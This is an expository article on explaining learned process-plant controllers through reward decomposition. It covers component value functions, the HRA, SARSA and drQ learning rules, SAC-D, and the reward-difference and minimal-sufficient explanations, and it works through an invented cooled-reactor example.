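# Explaining learned plant controllers by splitting their value into objectives

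## What does it mean to split a plant controller's value into objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a plant, usually a simulated one, gets a numerical score after each move, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total score. In process plants, the score usually combines several of the owner's objectives, such as energy cost, product quality and throughput, with penalties for breaking limits. Reward decomposition explains such a controller by keeping the parts of the score separate and forecasting each one, so that an operator can see which objectives a move is expected to help and which it is expected to harm.

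A learned controller might raise the coolant flow to a reactor that is still within its temperature limit. It could be doing this to prevent a temperature excursion two minutes from now, to slow a side reaction that spoils the product, or to allow more feed. The operator would want to respond differently in each case, perhaps by checking a thermocouple in the first and calling the laboratory in the second, but sees only a new flow set-point.

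Questions like this affect whether a plant will use such a controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which examines a controller that Lademann and colleagues used on a real energy system, treats both performance and operator acceptance as conditions for deployment. It also warns that explaining individual actions may not be enough, because a controller that performs well can run the plant in patterns quite different from the rule-based ones its operators know.

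### State, move, reward and value

The *state* is what the controller knows about the plant at one moment, such as temperatures, flows, levels and analyser readings. A *move* is one action of the controller, and what counts as a move depends on the controller's role. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation plant, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roles. A learned controller can retune an existing PID loop (the standard industrial feedback loop), replace that loop, work with a model-based optimiser, or choose set-points and schedules for the loops beneath it. Even with the same pipes and valves, a move may therefore be a change of gain, valve position or set-point.

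After each move, the plant or its simulator returns a *reward*, a single number for that step. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the state to a move. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

The *Q-value* of a move is the expected discounted future reward if the controller makes that move now and follows its policy afterwards. Q-values are defined even for moves the policy would not have chosen, so they can help explain a choice by comparing it with the alternatives. In many training methods, a neural network called the *critic* estimates Q-values, and the policy is updated to favor moves with higher estimates.

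A single Q-value explains very little. Suppose the critic gives 0.9 to raising the coolant flow and 0.4 to leaving it alone. If someone asked why the controller raised the flow, an engineer could only answer that 0.9 is more than 0.4. Erwig, Fern and colleagues call this the trivial explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). They propose keeping the value for each objective separate so that people can inspect them before they are added together.

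### A cooled reactor with five objectives

Consider an invented reactor with an exothermic reaction, a cooling jacket and a controller that sets the coolant flow and the feed rate every 20 seconds. Its discount factor is 0.9. The state includes the present coolant flow and feed rate, since one penalty depends on how far the next move departs from them. Engineers have written the reward as a weighted sum of five *reward components*:

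| Reward component | Reward at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | minus the power of pump and chiller, in hundreds of kW | 0.5 |
| Off-spec product | minus the kilograms of off-spec product made | 1 |
| Throughput | plus the kilograms of product made | 0.1 |
| Temperature limit | minus the square of the degrees above 95 °C | 1 |
| Abrupt moves | minus the squared changes in coolant flow and feed rate, in percentage points of range | 0.01 |

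Real projects use similar rewards. The controller of Lademann and colleagues uses a weighted sum of monetary and non-monetary costs. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) studies a polymerisation reactor with a cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger. The aim is to make more product or shorten the batch, with a large penalty for violating constraints and a further penalty on large steps in the physical inputs.

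### Why the value splits when the reward is a sum

Write the reward as a weighted sum of *m* components:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the *component value*: the Q-value that counts only component *i*, with the controller following policy π after the first move. The *composite value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the ordinary Q-value for the whole reward. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, so that the sums converge, the composite value is the same weighted sum of the component values:

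$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_i w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i w_i\sum_{t}\gamma^tR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^tR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_iQ_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The first line is the definition. The second changes the order of addition, and the third uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) give the same proof at greater length in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One possible future of the reactor can be written as a table with a row for each step and a column for each objective. The column totals add up to the grand total, and they still do after averaging over many possible futures.

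For the component values to sum to the controller's total value, they must all assume the same policy. Suppose the energy value came from a controller trained only to save energy. That controller would throttle the coolant and cut the feed, so its forecast energy cost would be close to zero. If we added this to a throughput forecast from a controller trained only to maximize throughput, the sum would describe full production with almost no cooling, which no single controller can deliver. When the components do share a policy, they sum correctly whether that policy is good or bad, but training a critic so that all its components describe the policy in use takes some care.

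The reward must be a weighted sum of its components, but the components themselves can be nonlinear. For example, the theorem applies to the reactor's limit penalty, which is zero up to 95 °C and then rises with the square of the excess. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions about learned controllers in ordinary language, uses a reward built from squared level errors and squared changes in pump voltage, which can also be split. The proof doesn't cover a reward that multiplies its components together.

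Because the component values don't include the weights, an engineer can change a weight and immediately recompute what the present policy is worth under the new priorities. One limit MacGlashan and colleagues list is that the component values describe only the policy the controller has learned. A controller retrained on the new weights would follow a different policy, so the recomputed value doesn't predict what it would do.

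### What a component value measures

Suppose the reactor is at 93 °C and the controller raises the coolant flow from 40 to 48 percent of its range. After weighting, the component values of that move might be −2.3 for energy, −1.1 for off-spec product, +6.0 for throughput, −0.9 for the temperature limit and −0.8 for abrupt moves. They add up to a composite value of 0.9.

These numbers are all in units of weighted reward, not money or electricity, which makes it possible to compare kilograms with squared degrees. If the pump and chiller draw a steady 46 kW, the energy component is −0.46 at each step and −0.23 after weighting, and the discounted sum over all future steps is ten times that, or −2.3. Doubling the energy weight while keeping the same policy would change the displayed value to −4.6 without changing electricity use. Discounting also makes the value depend on when energy is used.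 Drawing 60 kW now and 30 kW later scores worse than drawing 30 kW now and 60 kW later, although the total energy used is the same.

Most of the +6.0 would probably be there under any sensible move, since the reactor keeps making product either way, so it also doesn't show that the controller raised the flow for the sake of throughput. Finding the reason for a move requires comparing it with another move.

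A component value also has a limited reach into the future. A common rule of thumb puts its effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) states and uses this rule. Multiplying the number of steps by the length of a step gives the horizon in physical time. The reactor has a discount factor of 0.9 and 20-second steps, the same settings Kim and colleagues used to train a controller for a simulated system of four connected water tanks. Its horizon is therefore ten steps, or 200 seconds.

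The cut-off is gradual. The first ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight and the next ten about 23 percent. An hour is 180 steps, so a reward an hour away has a weight of 0.9 to the power 180, or about six billionths. This may not matter much for the tanks, since their set-points changed every 800 seconds in training. It can matter a lot for a reactor, because quality measurements often arrive late. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) simulates a water-cooled batch reactor in which the concentrations of reactant and product become available only at the end of the batch, to mimic plants that cannot measure quality as they run. If a spoiled batch reduced the reward by 1,000 units an hour from now, it would lower the current off-spec value by about 0.000006.

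So an operator who sees an off-spec value near zero should not conclude that the product is safe, because the value may be low only because the controller never took the late effect into account. The value is still an accurate and useful description of the controller, but it could badly mislead the operator about the plant.

Engineers can lengthen the horizon. Holme and colleagues choose the physical time they want to cover and set γ to one minus the step length divided by that time. For a one-hour horizon with 20-second steps, γ is about 0.994, and a reward an hour away keeps some 37 percent of its weight. A longer horizon makes training harder, because credit or blame for each outcome has to be divided among more actions. Enough training can overcome this difficulty. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a game-playing system with steps of 0.133 seconds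 kept improving as its horizon grew from 180 seconds to between 6 and 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. Longer steps are the easier way to extend the horizon. The controller of Lademann and colleagues acts every 180 seconds, so even a discount factor of 0.9 would give it a horizon of half an hour.

### Objectives and measurements

Other explanations trace a move back to the controller's inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for an industrial compressed-air system. It probes the policy with constructed states, computes how sharply the output responds to each input, and applies SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to their contribution. These methods show an operator which measurement the controller reacted to, while reward decomposition shows which objective the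 reaction serves.

Kim and colleagues explained their four-tank controller both by its inputs and by its objectives. Attribution to inputs showed that the first pump responded mainly to the level error in the second tank, and the second pump to the error in the first. The split by objective and by time showed that the controller worked first on the tracking penalty for the second tank and only later on both penalties together. The two explanations are fairly similar for that plant because each level error feeds its own penalty. They differ more in the cooled reactor, where one temperature reading bears on the limit penalty, off-spec product and the energy bill. There, "the controller raised the flow because the temperature rose" is true but doesn't tell the operator which of these objectives the controller was serving.

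Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also separate input attribution from reward decomposition. They class the first as feature importance and group the second with methods that explain behaviour through the learning process and the task. They think reward-based explanations may help lay people but need further work before people can act on them. A control room could show both input attribution and reward decomposition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with saliency maps, which mark the inputs that matter most to a decision.

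### Where the idea came from

Researchers split rewards before they used the split to explain anything. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Russell and Zimdars, who in 2003 proposed Q-decomposition, in which several sub-agents each learn the value of their own share of the reward and a central arbitrator picks the move with the highest total. Later work mostly aimed to speed up learning. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) learned a separate value for each component, reasoning that each component depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to approximate. Their system exceeded human scores at the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

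In 2018, Erwig and colleagues used the split to explain a controller's choices. They tested it in a small grid world where a program collects fruit while avoiding lightning, with one reward type for each piece of fruit and one for being struck. They noticed that their problem was identical to Russell and Zimdars's if each sub-agent stood for a type of reward, so they could use the same learning algorithm unchanged. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), then examined whether the older algorithms were suitable for explanation. They found that some that had worked well enough for speeding up learning produced component values that did not match the behaviour of the controller they were supposed to describe.

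## How are component values learned so that they describe the controller in use?

A critic learns by correcting its own forecasts. After each step, the training software knows the old state, the move, the reward and the new state. It can then compare the critic's old forecast with a better-informed one, made up of the reward that actually arrived and the discounted value of what comes next. To learn component values, engineers record each component's reward separately and apply the same correction to each:

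$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one step shifts the estimate. *a′* is the next move, made in the new state *s′*. The move engineers choose for *a′* determines which controller the component values describe.

### Three rules for the next move

In the simplest setting, the critic is a table with one number for each combination of state, move and component. Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote three existing methods as one table-based algorithm in which only the next move changes:

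| Method | Next move *a′* in the correction | Controller that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) | the best move for component *i* alone | a different controller for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA | the move the controller really makes next, including random ones | the controller as it explores during training |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | the best move for the weighted sum | the controller that always picks the highest composite value |

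All three methods use the sum of the component values to choose real moves. During training, they also explore by sometimes making a random move to learn its effect.

Suppose a site has surplus steam in an accumulator. The controller can send it to a turbine and export the electricity, which earns 10 in the energy component, or send it to the process, which earns 15 in the throughput component. It can also hold the steam for another step. The controller can use the steam only once, so it can't earn both rewards.

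Under HRA, the energy component for the full accumulator is 10, because exporting is best for energy. The throughput component is 15, because feeding the process is best for throughput. The two add up to 25, which no controller can achieve. Under drQ, both components use the move with the highest total value, which is to feed the process, so the accumulator is worth 0 for energy and 15 for throughput, a total of 15.

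The inflated total can also change what the controller does. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and, for SARSA, a 10 percent chance at each step of picking one of the three moves at random. Holding the steam for one more step then has these values:

| Method | Energy | Throughput | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| drQ | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Feeding the process now earns 15, and SARSA and drQ both rank this above holding the steam. Under HRA, holding has the higher value at this step and at every later one, so the controller holds the steam forever and earns nothing. An engineer who inspected its component values would still see high forecasts for both energy and throughput.

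*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor. HRA adds up the best outcome for each component, when it should find the move with the best total. The sum of the separate best outcomes is never smaller than the best total for a single move, and it is larger whenever the components disagree about the best move. When a controller can collect only one of two rewards, waiting looks best once the discount factor exceeds the larger reward's share of the total. For the steam, this share is 15/25, or 0.6.

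Laroche and colleagues also saw the effect in a simplified Pac-Man game with one component for each possible fruit position. With a discount factor of 0.9, the HRA player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but a value that low would shorten the cooled reactor's effective horizon to about 33 seconds. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't arise if no move is worse for any component than losing one turn, and they give resource scheduling as a case where this may hold. Steam export doesn't meet this condition, because it removes the chance of extra throughput.

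Van Seijen and colleagues, who introduced HRA, noted that its summed values don't generally lead to the best policy. They also tried a version in which *a′* is a uniformly random move. Its component values all assume the same policy, so they add up exactly, and this version gave HRA its best results in a fruit-collecting task. But it would explain a plant controller poorly, because its forecasts would be for a reactor whose coolant valve moves at random after the first step. Almost every move would then appear to lead to a temperature excursion.

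### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that learning each component separately leads to a globally optimal policy with SARSA but not with ordinary Q-learning. The drQ rule comes from later work on cooperating agents, where nobody had settled whether it converged. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, with probability one, every component value converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

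The proof covers a finite table of states and moves. The controller must update every state-move pair infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. These are the standard conditions for ordinary Q-learning.

The sum of the components follows ordinary Q-learning, so it was already known to converge. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components because the next move depends on all of them, so each component's target can jump while the ranking of the moves is still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that, after a finite number of updates, the update rule becomes a contraction, a mapping that shrinks the remaining error each time it is applied. Its fixed point is the correct set of component values.

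When two moves tie, the component values depend on which one is chosen. If exporting the steam also earned 15, the accumulator would be worth 15 either way, but the split could be 15 for energy and nothing for throughput, or the reverse. Near-ties cause a similar problem in practice, because a small estimation error can change which move looks best. The component values can then change a great deal while the composite value barely changes.

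*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* proves that the sum of the components converges for a broad family of methods that choose the next move jointly, but argues that a single component has no meaning of its own because it doesn't solve its own optimisation problem. This seems too strong for explanation, where a component only needs to forecast one kind of reward under the shared policy. The drQ values do this once they have converged. The objection has more force earlier in training, when the shared policy is still changing.

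Laroche and colleagues prove that choosing the next move jointly leads to the optimal policy when every component has access to the full state. Engineers might prefer to give the energy component only the power and flow readings, because a smaller problem is easier to learn, but they would then lose this guarantee. The energy component must reflect what the whole controller will do next, which may depend on a temperature or an analyser reading that the component doesn't receive. However, Laroche and colleagues never saw the method fail to converge in their own experiments with partial inputs.

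### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Most plants have too many states for a table of values, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also built neural-network versions of the three methods. The drQ version stores past steps and draws random batches from them. For each sampled step, it finds the next move with the highest total value across components and uses that move to correct every component's estimate.

They compared the three versions in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold bars and two treasures. The reward is −10 for a cliff, +10 for gold and +15 for the better treasure. An episode ends when the controller reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, so at intervals during training they calculated the current policy's true component values and measured the average gap between these and the learned values.

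The gap fell to nearly zero for the drQ and SARSA versions, and both found the best route. For HRA it stayed large, and the controller never learned the route. In the cell just below the treasure, it kept walking into the wall on its right until time ran out. Its gold component forecast reward as if the controller would go on to fetch the gold, and its treasure component as if it would take the treasure. Stepping up to the treasure would end the episode and remove the expected gold, while walking into the wall kept both rewards in the forecast. This is essentially the same error as with the steam.

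The networks in this test were linear, with one input for each grid position, so they could represent the true values exactly. The test is therefore good evidence that the drQ rule leads to the right values when a network can represent them, but much weaker evidence that a large network would learn accurate values for a plant.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently. The drQ and SARSA versions learned to land consistently, although shaping rewards determined most of their choices. The HRA controller got worse with training and came to prefer crashing. In one state shortly before a crash, it chose not to fire an engine because its component values favoured avoiding the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the failure to optimising each component separately, though some of HRA's penalty values also had the wrong sign, which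 may have made it worse.

### Why SARSA values include exploratory mistakes

Decomposed SARSA did about as well as drQ in both tests, but Juozapaitis and colleagues still consider it unsuitable for explanation. SARSA learns the value of the controller as it behaves in training, including its random moves. Engineers normally turn off the random moves before they deploy the controller, so SARSA's component values describe a worse controller than the one in use.

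Suppose that training randomly cuts the cooled reactor's coolant on 2 percent of steps near the temperature limit, and that each cut adds 50 in limit penalties. The expected penalty is then 1 per step. If the reactor stays near the limit and the discount factor is 0.9, the temperature component of a safe move is −9. The controller in use never makes these cuts, so the true value may be zero. An operator would see a serious temperature risk that comes entirely from training.

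Reducing the exploration doesn't solve this. An explanation compares the chosen move with moves that the controller rejected, and the critic can estimate the values of those moves accurately only if the controller sometimes tries them. With drQ, the controller can explore freely, because the correction uses the next move with the highest summed value, whatever the controller did next.

If the plant runs with random moves still switched on, SARSA's values describe the controller in use, and drQ's forecast is too favourable.

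### Continuous moves and SAC-D

A coolant valve can take any position, so the software can't list every move and pick the one with the highest sum. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the controller a limited set of larger moves. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with a robot arm in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*. The controller picks a pixel in an image of the workspace, and a fixed grasping routine runs at that spot. One component scores the object's shape and another its colour, and training corrects both using the pixel with the highest sum. A plant controller that chose among five set-point changes could use drQ in much the same way.

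For truly continuous moves, engineers usually train a policy network alongside the critic, and every component uses the policy's next move. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this for a two-legged robot, instead of using a separate best move for each component as HRA does.

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. An engineer gives the critic one output for each reward component, trains each output with the learning algorithm's usual correction, and sums the outputs whenever the algorithm improves the policy. They applied the procedure to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and called the result SAC-D.

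SAC rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which stops it from settling on one behaviour too early. This extra reward is the *entropy bonus*. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because a policy that seeks out high values tends to find the places where a critic is too optimistic. One round of SAC-D training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of past steps from memory, each with its list of component rewards.
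2. The current policy supplies a next move for each new state.
3. The software adds the entropy bonus to the list as one more component.
4. It calculates the weighted sum of the component values for each of the two critics and selects the critic with the lower sum.
5. It takes all the component values from that critic and uses them to correct every output of both critics.
6. It adjusts the policy towards moves with a higher composite value, including the entropy component.

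In steps 2 to 5, the correction target for component *i* is

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a';\bar\theta_{j^*}),\qquad j^*=\arg\min_{j\in\{1,2\}}\sum_k w_kQ_k(s',a';\bar\theta_j)$$

where θ̄ denotes slowly updated copies of the two critics, which keep the targets steady.

SAC-D compares the two critics' totals and uses all the component values from the critic with the lower total. Suppose the first critic gives −2 for energy and +6 for throughput, a total of 4, while the second gives −3 and +6.5, a total of 3.5. SAC-D uses the second critic's values. Taking the lower value for each component separately would combine −3 with +6, for a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's estimate. This pessimism builds up when there are many components.

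Giving the entropy bonus its own component also keeps it out of the plant's objectives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, trained real robot arms with one critic output for completing the task and another for grasping. Their correction for the task output contains an entropy bonus for the gripper's policy, so that output doesn't measure task success alone. This matters little for their purpose, which was faster learning, but an "energy" value that included a reward for randomness would be misleading in a control room.

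Li and colleagues call their critic a hybrid reward architecture, but both robot policies share it and its outputs are meant to add up to the value of their joint behaviour. An engineer therefore can't tell from the name alone which rule a system uses. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives formulas for separate and joint choice, which differ only in whether the next move maximises one component or the sum. Before explaining a controller, it is worth checking the line of code that chooses this move.

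SAC-D still has a mild form of the SARSA problem. Its critics learn the value of a policy that draws moves at random around a central one, but MacGlashan and colleagues tested their controllers with the central move only. If a plant also uses only the central move, the component values will include the effect of random variation that is absent in operation. This could matter near a steep limit penalty. An engineer could correct it by freezing the policy and training the critics a little longer, with the central move as the next move.

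### How SAC-D performed

Learning several values is harder than learning one, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether this makes the controller worse. They trained SAC and three versions of SAC-D on eight standard simulations, mostly of walking and running robots, using previously published SAC settings. The naive version, which takes the lower of the two critics' values for each component, did significantly worse than SAC.

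Taking the minimum on the sum removed most of the difference. The third version adds conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). A critic's outputs all share inner layers, so a correction that improves the energy forecast can worsen the throughput forecast. At each step, CAGrad reweights the corrections so that the component that benefits least improves as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to components with very large errors. With CAGrad, SAC-D scored slightly above SAC overall, though its results varied more. It did much better than SAC on a two-legged walker that has to cross obstacles.

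In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SAC-D without CAGrad did far worse than the other methods. Episodes in Ant rarely end in failure, so the memory holds few examples of it. When an episode does end this way, progress, control costs and every other component stop at once, which leaves large errors in the separate forecasts. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that positive and negative errors partly cancel out in an ordinary critic. When they removed the early endings from the simulation, SAC and SAC-D performed much more similarly. A simulated plant that ends an episode at each rare emergency shutdown could cause the same problem.

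CAGrad is also slow. On the obstacle course, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser for the extra calculation and think that a better one could reduce the slowdown. If a plant's simulator is slow, it may take up most of the training time anyway.

None of the eight simulations is a process plant. The scores measure how well the controllers performed, so they show that the critic can be split without reducing performance, but not that the separate values were accurate.

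### Adding component values to a finished controller

An engineer may have to explain a controller whose critic learned only the total value, or one that came without a critic. The engineer needs a forecast of each component under the existing policy, which can stay unchanged. There are three main ways to get this forecast.

The first method is to run the fixed policy many times, add up the discounted rewards each component earns, and train a separate neural network to predict these sums from the state and the move. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) applies this to two controllers of computer networks, one that chooses the quality of streamed video and one that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. Both depend on outside conditions that are hard to model, so *CrystalBox* runs them in simulators that replay recordings of real network traffic.

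Some training runs followed the policy throughout, while others began with an exploratory move and then followed the policy. Only the second kind gave the network examples of moves the controller would never make, which operators often ask about.

On held-out recordings, the network predicted every component in both applications more accurately than two methods that simulated possible futures on demand. It also took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the simulations. Training the policy and the predictor together didn't help. Putting more weight on the predictor made the policy worse and didn't improve the predictor, probably because the policy it was predicting kept changing.

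The method needs a simulator, realistic recordings of outside conditions, and rewards that arrive often. Patel and colleagues note that both of their applications give an informative reward at every step, which keeps the sums from varying too widely. Energy use and throughput on a plant usually provide such rewards, but a penalty for a rare limit violation doesn't, and it might take a very large number of runs to estimate well.

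The second way is to evaluate the policy from stored data. The engineer freezes the policy and trains a new critic with the correction from the start of this section, using as *a′* the move the frozen policy would make in the new state. This doesn't require a simulator, and the stored moves can come from another controller or from human operators. The records must be complete enough to reconstruct the state and every component reward, and they must contain moves like the ones the explanation will compare. If operators have always held the coolant flow between 35 and 45 percent, the critic's value for 60 percent is a guess. Because each estimate builds on estimates for later states, an error in that guess can also spread to other states.

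The third way is to simulate the two moves when the operator asks. The engineer sets the simulator to the plant's present state, makes the first move, lets the policy continue, and adds up the discounted rewards for each component. The engineer then repeats the run from the same state with the alternative move. If the plant or its surroundings vary at random, the engineer averages over many pairs of runs. This method requires no training, only reward code that reports each component separately. Kim and colleagues use a language model to rewrite existing reward code so that it does this.

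For the cooled reactor, 44 steps, or just under 15 minutes of simulated time, cover about 99 percent of the total weight. A delay of 250 milliseconds would hardly matter to a controller that acts every 20 seconds. It is harder to know what future conditions to assume. The simulations that Patel and colleagues tried were less accurate largely because they had to guess the coming network conditions from old recordings. A plant simulator would similarly need a forecast of feed quality and steam demand, and any error in its model of the reaction would carry over into the explanation.

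### Why the link is weaker for PPO

Component values fitted after the controller is trained can accurately forecast what a move will lead to but still explain poorly why the controller makes it. In SAC-D, training adjusts the policy directly towards moves with a higher sum of component values. If the critic overestimates the energy used by extra cooling, the policy will tend to avoid extra cooling, and the component values will show the mistake that led to this. A forecast fitted afterwards may get the energy use right and therefore not show the mistake.

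The difference matters most for methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improve the policy using rewards from sampled runs. PPO's critic usually estimates only the value of a state. A move's *advantage* is how much better or worse its outcome was than the critic's estimate for that state. Training then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely.

Engineers can split this calculation too. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, gave the critic one output for each reward term and calculated a separate advantage for each. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that adds together the policy corrections for the separate advantages. But the critic's outputs are values of states, so engineers can use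 them to forecast energy cost from the reactor's present condition but not to compare raising the coolant flow with leaving it alone. The advantages do refer to moves, but only to those the controller made in the sampled runs.

To compare two moves, an engineer would have to fit component Q-values to the finished PPO policy, for example by the method of Patel and colleagues. PPO never used those values to choose its moves. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that component values are less closely tied to decisions when a method improves the policy from observed returns.

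Munn and colleagues' method further weakens the link between the component values and the controller's choices. It divides the reward terms into task objectives and regularisers, which encourage smooth or efficient behaviour. When the two push the policy in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the regulariser's correction. CAGrad in SAC-D changes only how the critic learns, so the policy still aims for the highest weighted sum. Munn and colleagues' method changes how the policy itself is trained, so the policy may choose a move with a lower sum. For example, its fitted component values might add up to 0.9 for the move it makes and 1.0 for the alternative. Displaying those values would then give the operator reasons for a move that the controller didn't choose.

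## How do component values explain the choice between two moves?

An operator who questions a move usually has another one in mind. If the controller opens the coolant valve further, the operator may wonder why it didn't leave the valve alone. The critic can estimate component values for both moves, and subtracting one set from the other gives what Juozapaitis and colleagues call the *reward difference explanation* (RDX). For a chosen move *a* and a comparison move *b* in state *s*, the difference for component *i* is

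$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=w_i\big[Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b)\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the component's weight in the reward. A positive difference is an advantage of the chosen move and a negative one is a disadvantage. The differences add up to the gap between the two composite values, so they account for the whole preference.

Suppose the cooled reactor is running at a much higher feed rate than in the earlier example, and its temperature is close to the limit and rising. The controller raises the coolant flow by 10 percentage points. These are the invented component values, after weighting, for that move and for holding the flow where it is:

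| Component | Raise coolant flow | Hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Off-spec product | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Throughput | +24 | +22 | +2 |
| Temperature limit | −1 | −10 | +9 |
| Abrupt moves | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Raising the flow uses more energy and is a more abrupt change, but the controller predicts that it will prevent most of a temperature excursion and most of the off-spec product.

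### Why the largest value can mislead

Throughput would have by far the largest bar in a bar chart of the first column. But as in the earlier example, most of that value would be there under either move, so throughput contributes only 2 to the difference. If it were 24 under both moves, it would not affect the choice.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with a barn fire. Oxygen was one of the causes, but it doesn't explain why the barn burned and the neighbouring buildings didn't, because they had oxygen too. The paper cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires a cause that is present in the history of the first and missing from that of the second. In the reactor, most of the throughput value is common to both moves, so it explains little of the choice between them.

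The robot arm of Lu and colleagues shows the same problem with learned values. Their simplest explanation names the component with the highest value for the chosen move. In one scene, the arm picked a spot on a blue cube with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, so this explanation would name colour. But another spot on a blue cube had a slightly higher colour value (0.577) and a lower shape value (0.426), so the chosen spot was better only on shape.

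The absolute values also depend on arbitrary choices in how the reward is scored. Suppose the engineers had scored energy against an allowance of 200 kW and rewarded the controller for whatever it left unused. This would add 1 to the weighted reward at every step and 10 to the energy value of every move. The energy value would then be +1 instead of −9 for raising the flow, and +7 instead of −3 for holding it. As long as the plant keeps running, the controller would behave as before, and the difference between the two moves would still be −6.

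### The minimal sufficient explanation

Five differences are easy enough to read, but a reward with 15 components would give an operator a long list. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. With *d* as the total size of the disadvantages,

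$$d=\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i>d$$

The software can find this set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d*. If several sets of the same size have sums above *d*, this set is by definition the one with the largest sum.

The second part shows why the first set can't be any smaller. Take away its smallest advantage and call the sum of the rest *v*. The explanation then lists the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs *v*:

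$$v=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_i,\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{i\in M}-\Delta_i>v$$

For the reactor, the disadvantages are 6 for energy and 1 for abrupt moves, so *d* is 7. The temperature limit contributes an advantage of 9, which exceeds *d* by itself. Removing that advantage would leave the set empty, so *v* is 0 and either disadvantage alone exceeds *v*. The definition selects the larger one, energy. An operator would read that the controller raised the flow because avoiding the temperature limit outweighs the extra energy.

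That is correct, but it is easy to infer too much from it. The MSX omits off-spec product, even though the advantage there, 6, is as large as the energy disadvantage. Raising the flow would also have the higher value without the temperature limit, because off-spec product and throughput still contribute 8 against 7. The MSX gives the shortest proof that the chosen move has the higher value, so an operator who wants to know how the moves compare on every objective needs the full RDX.

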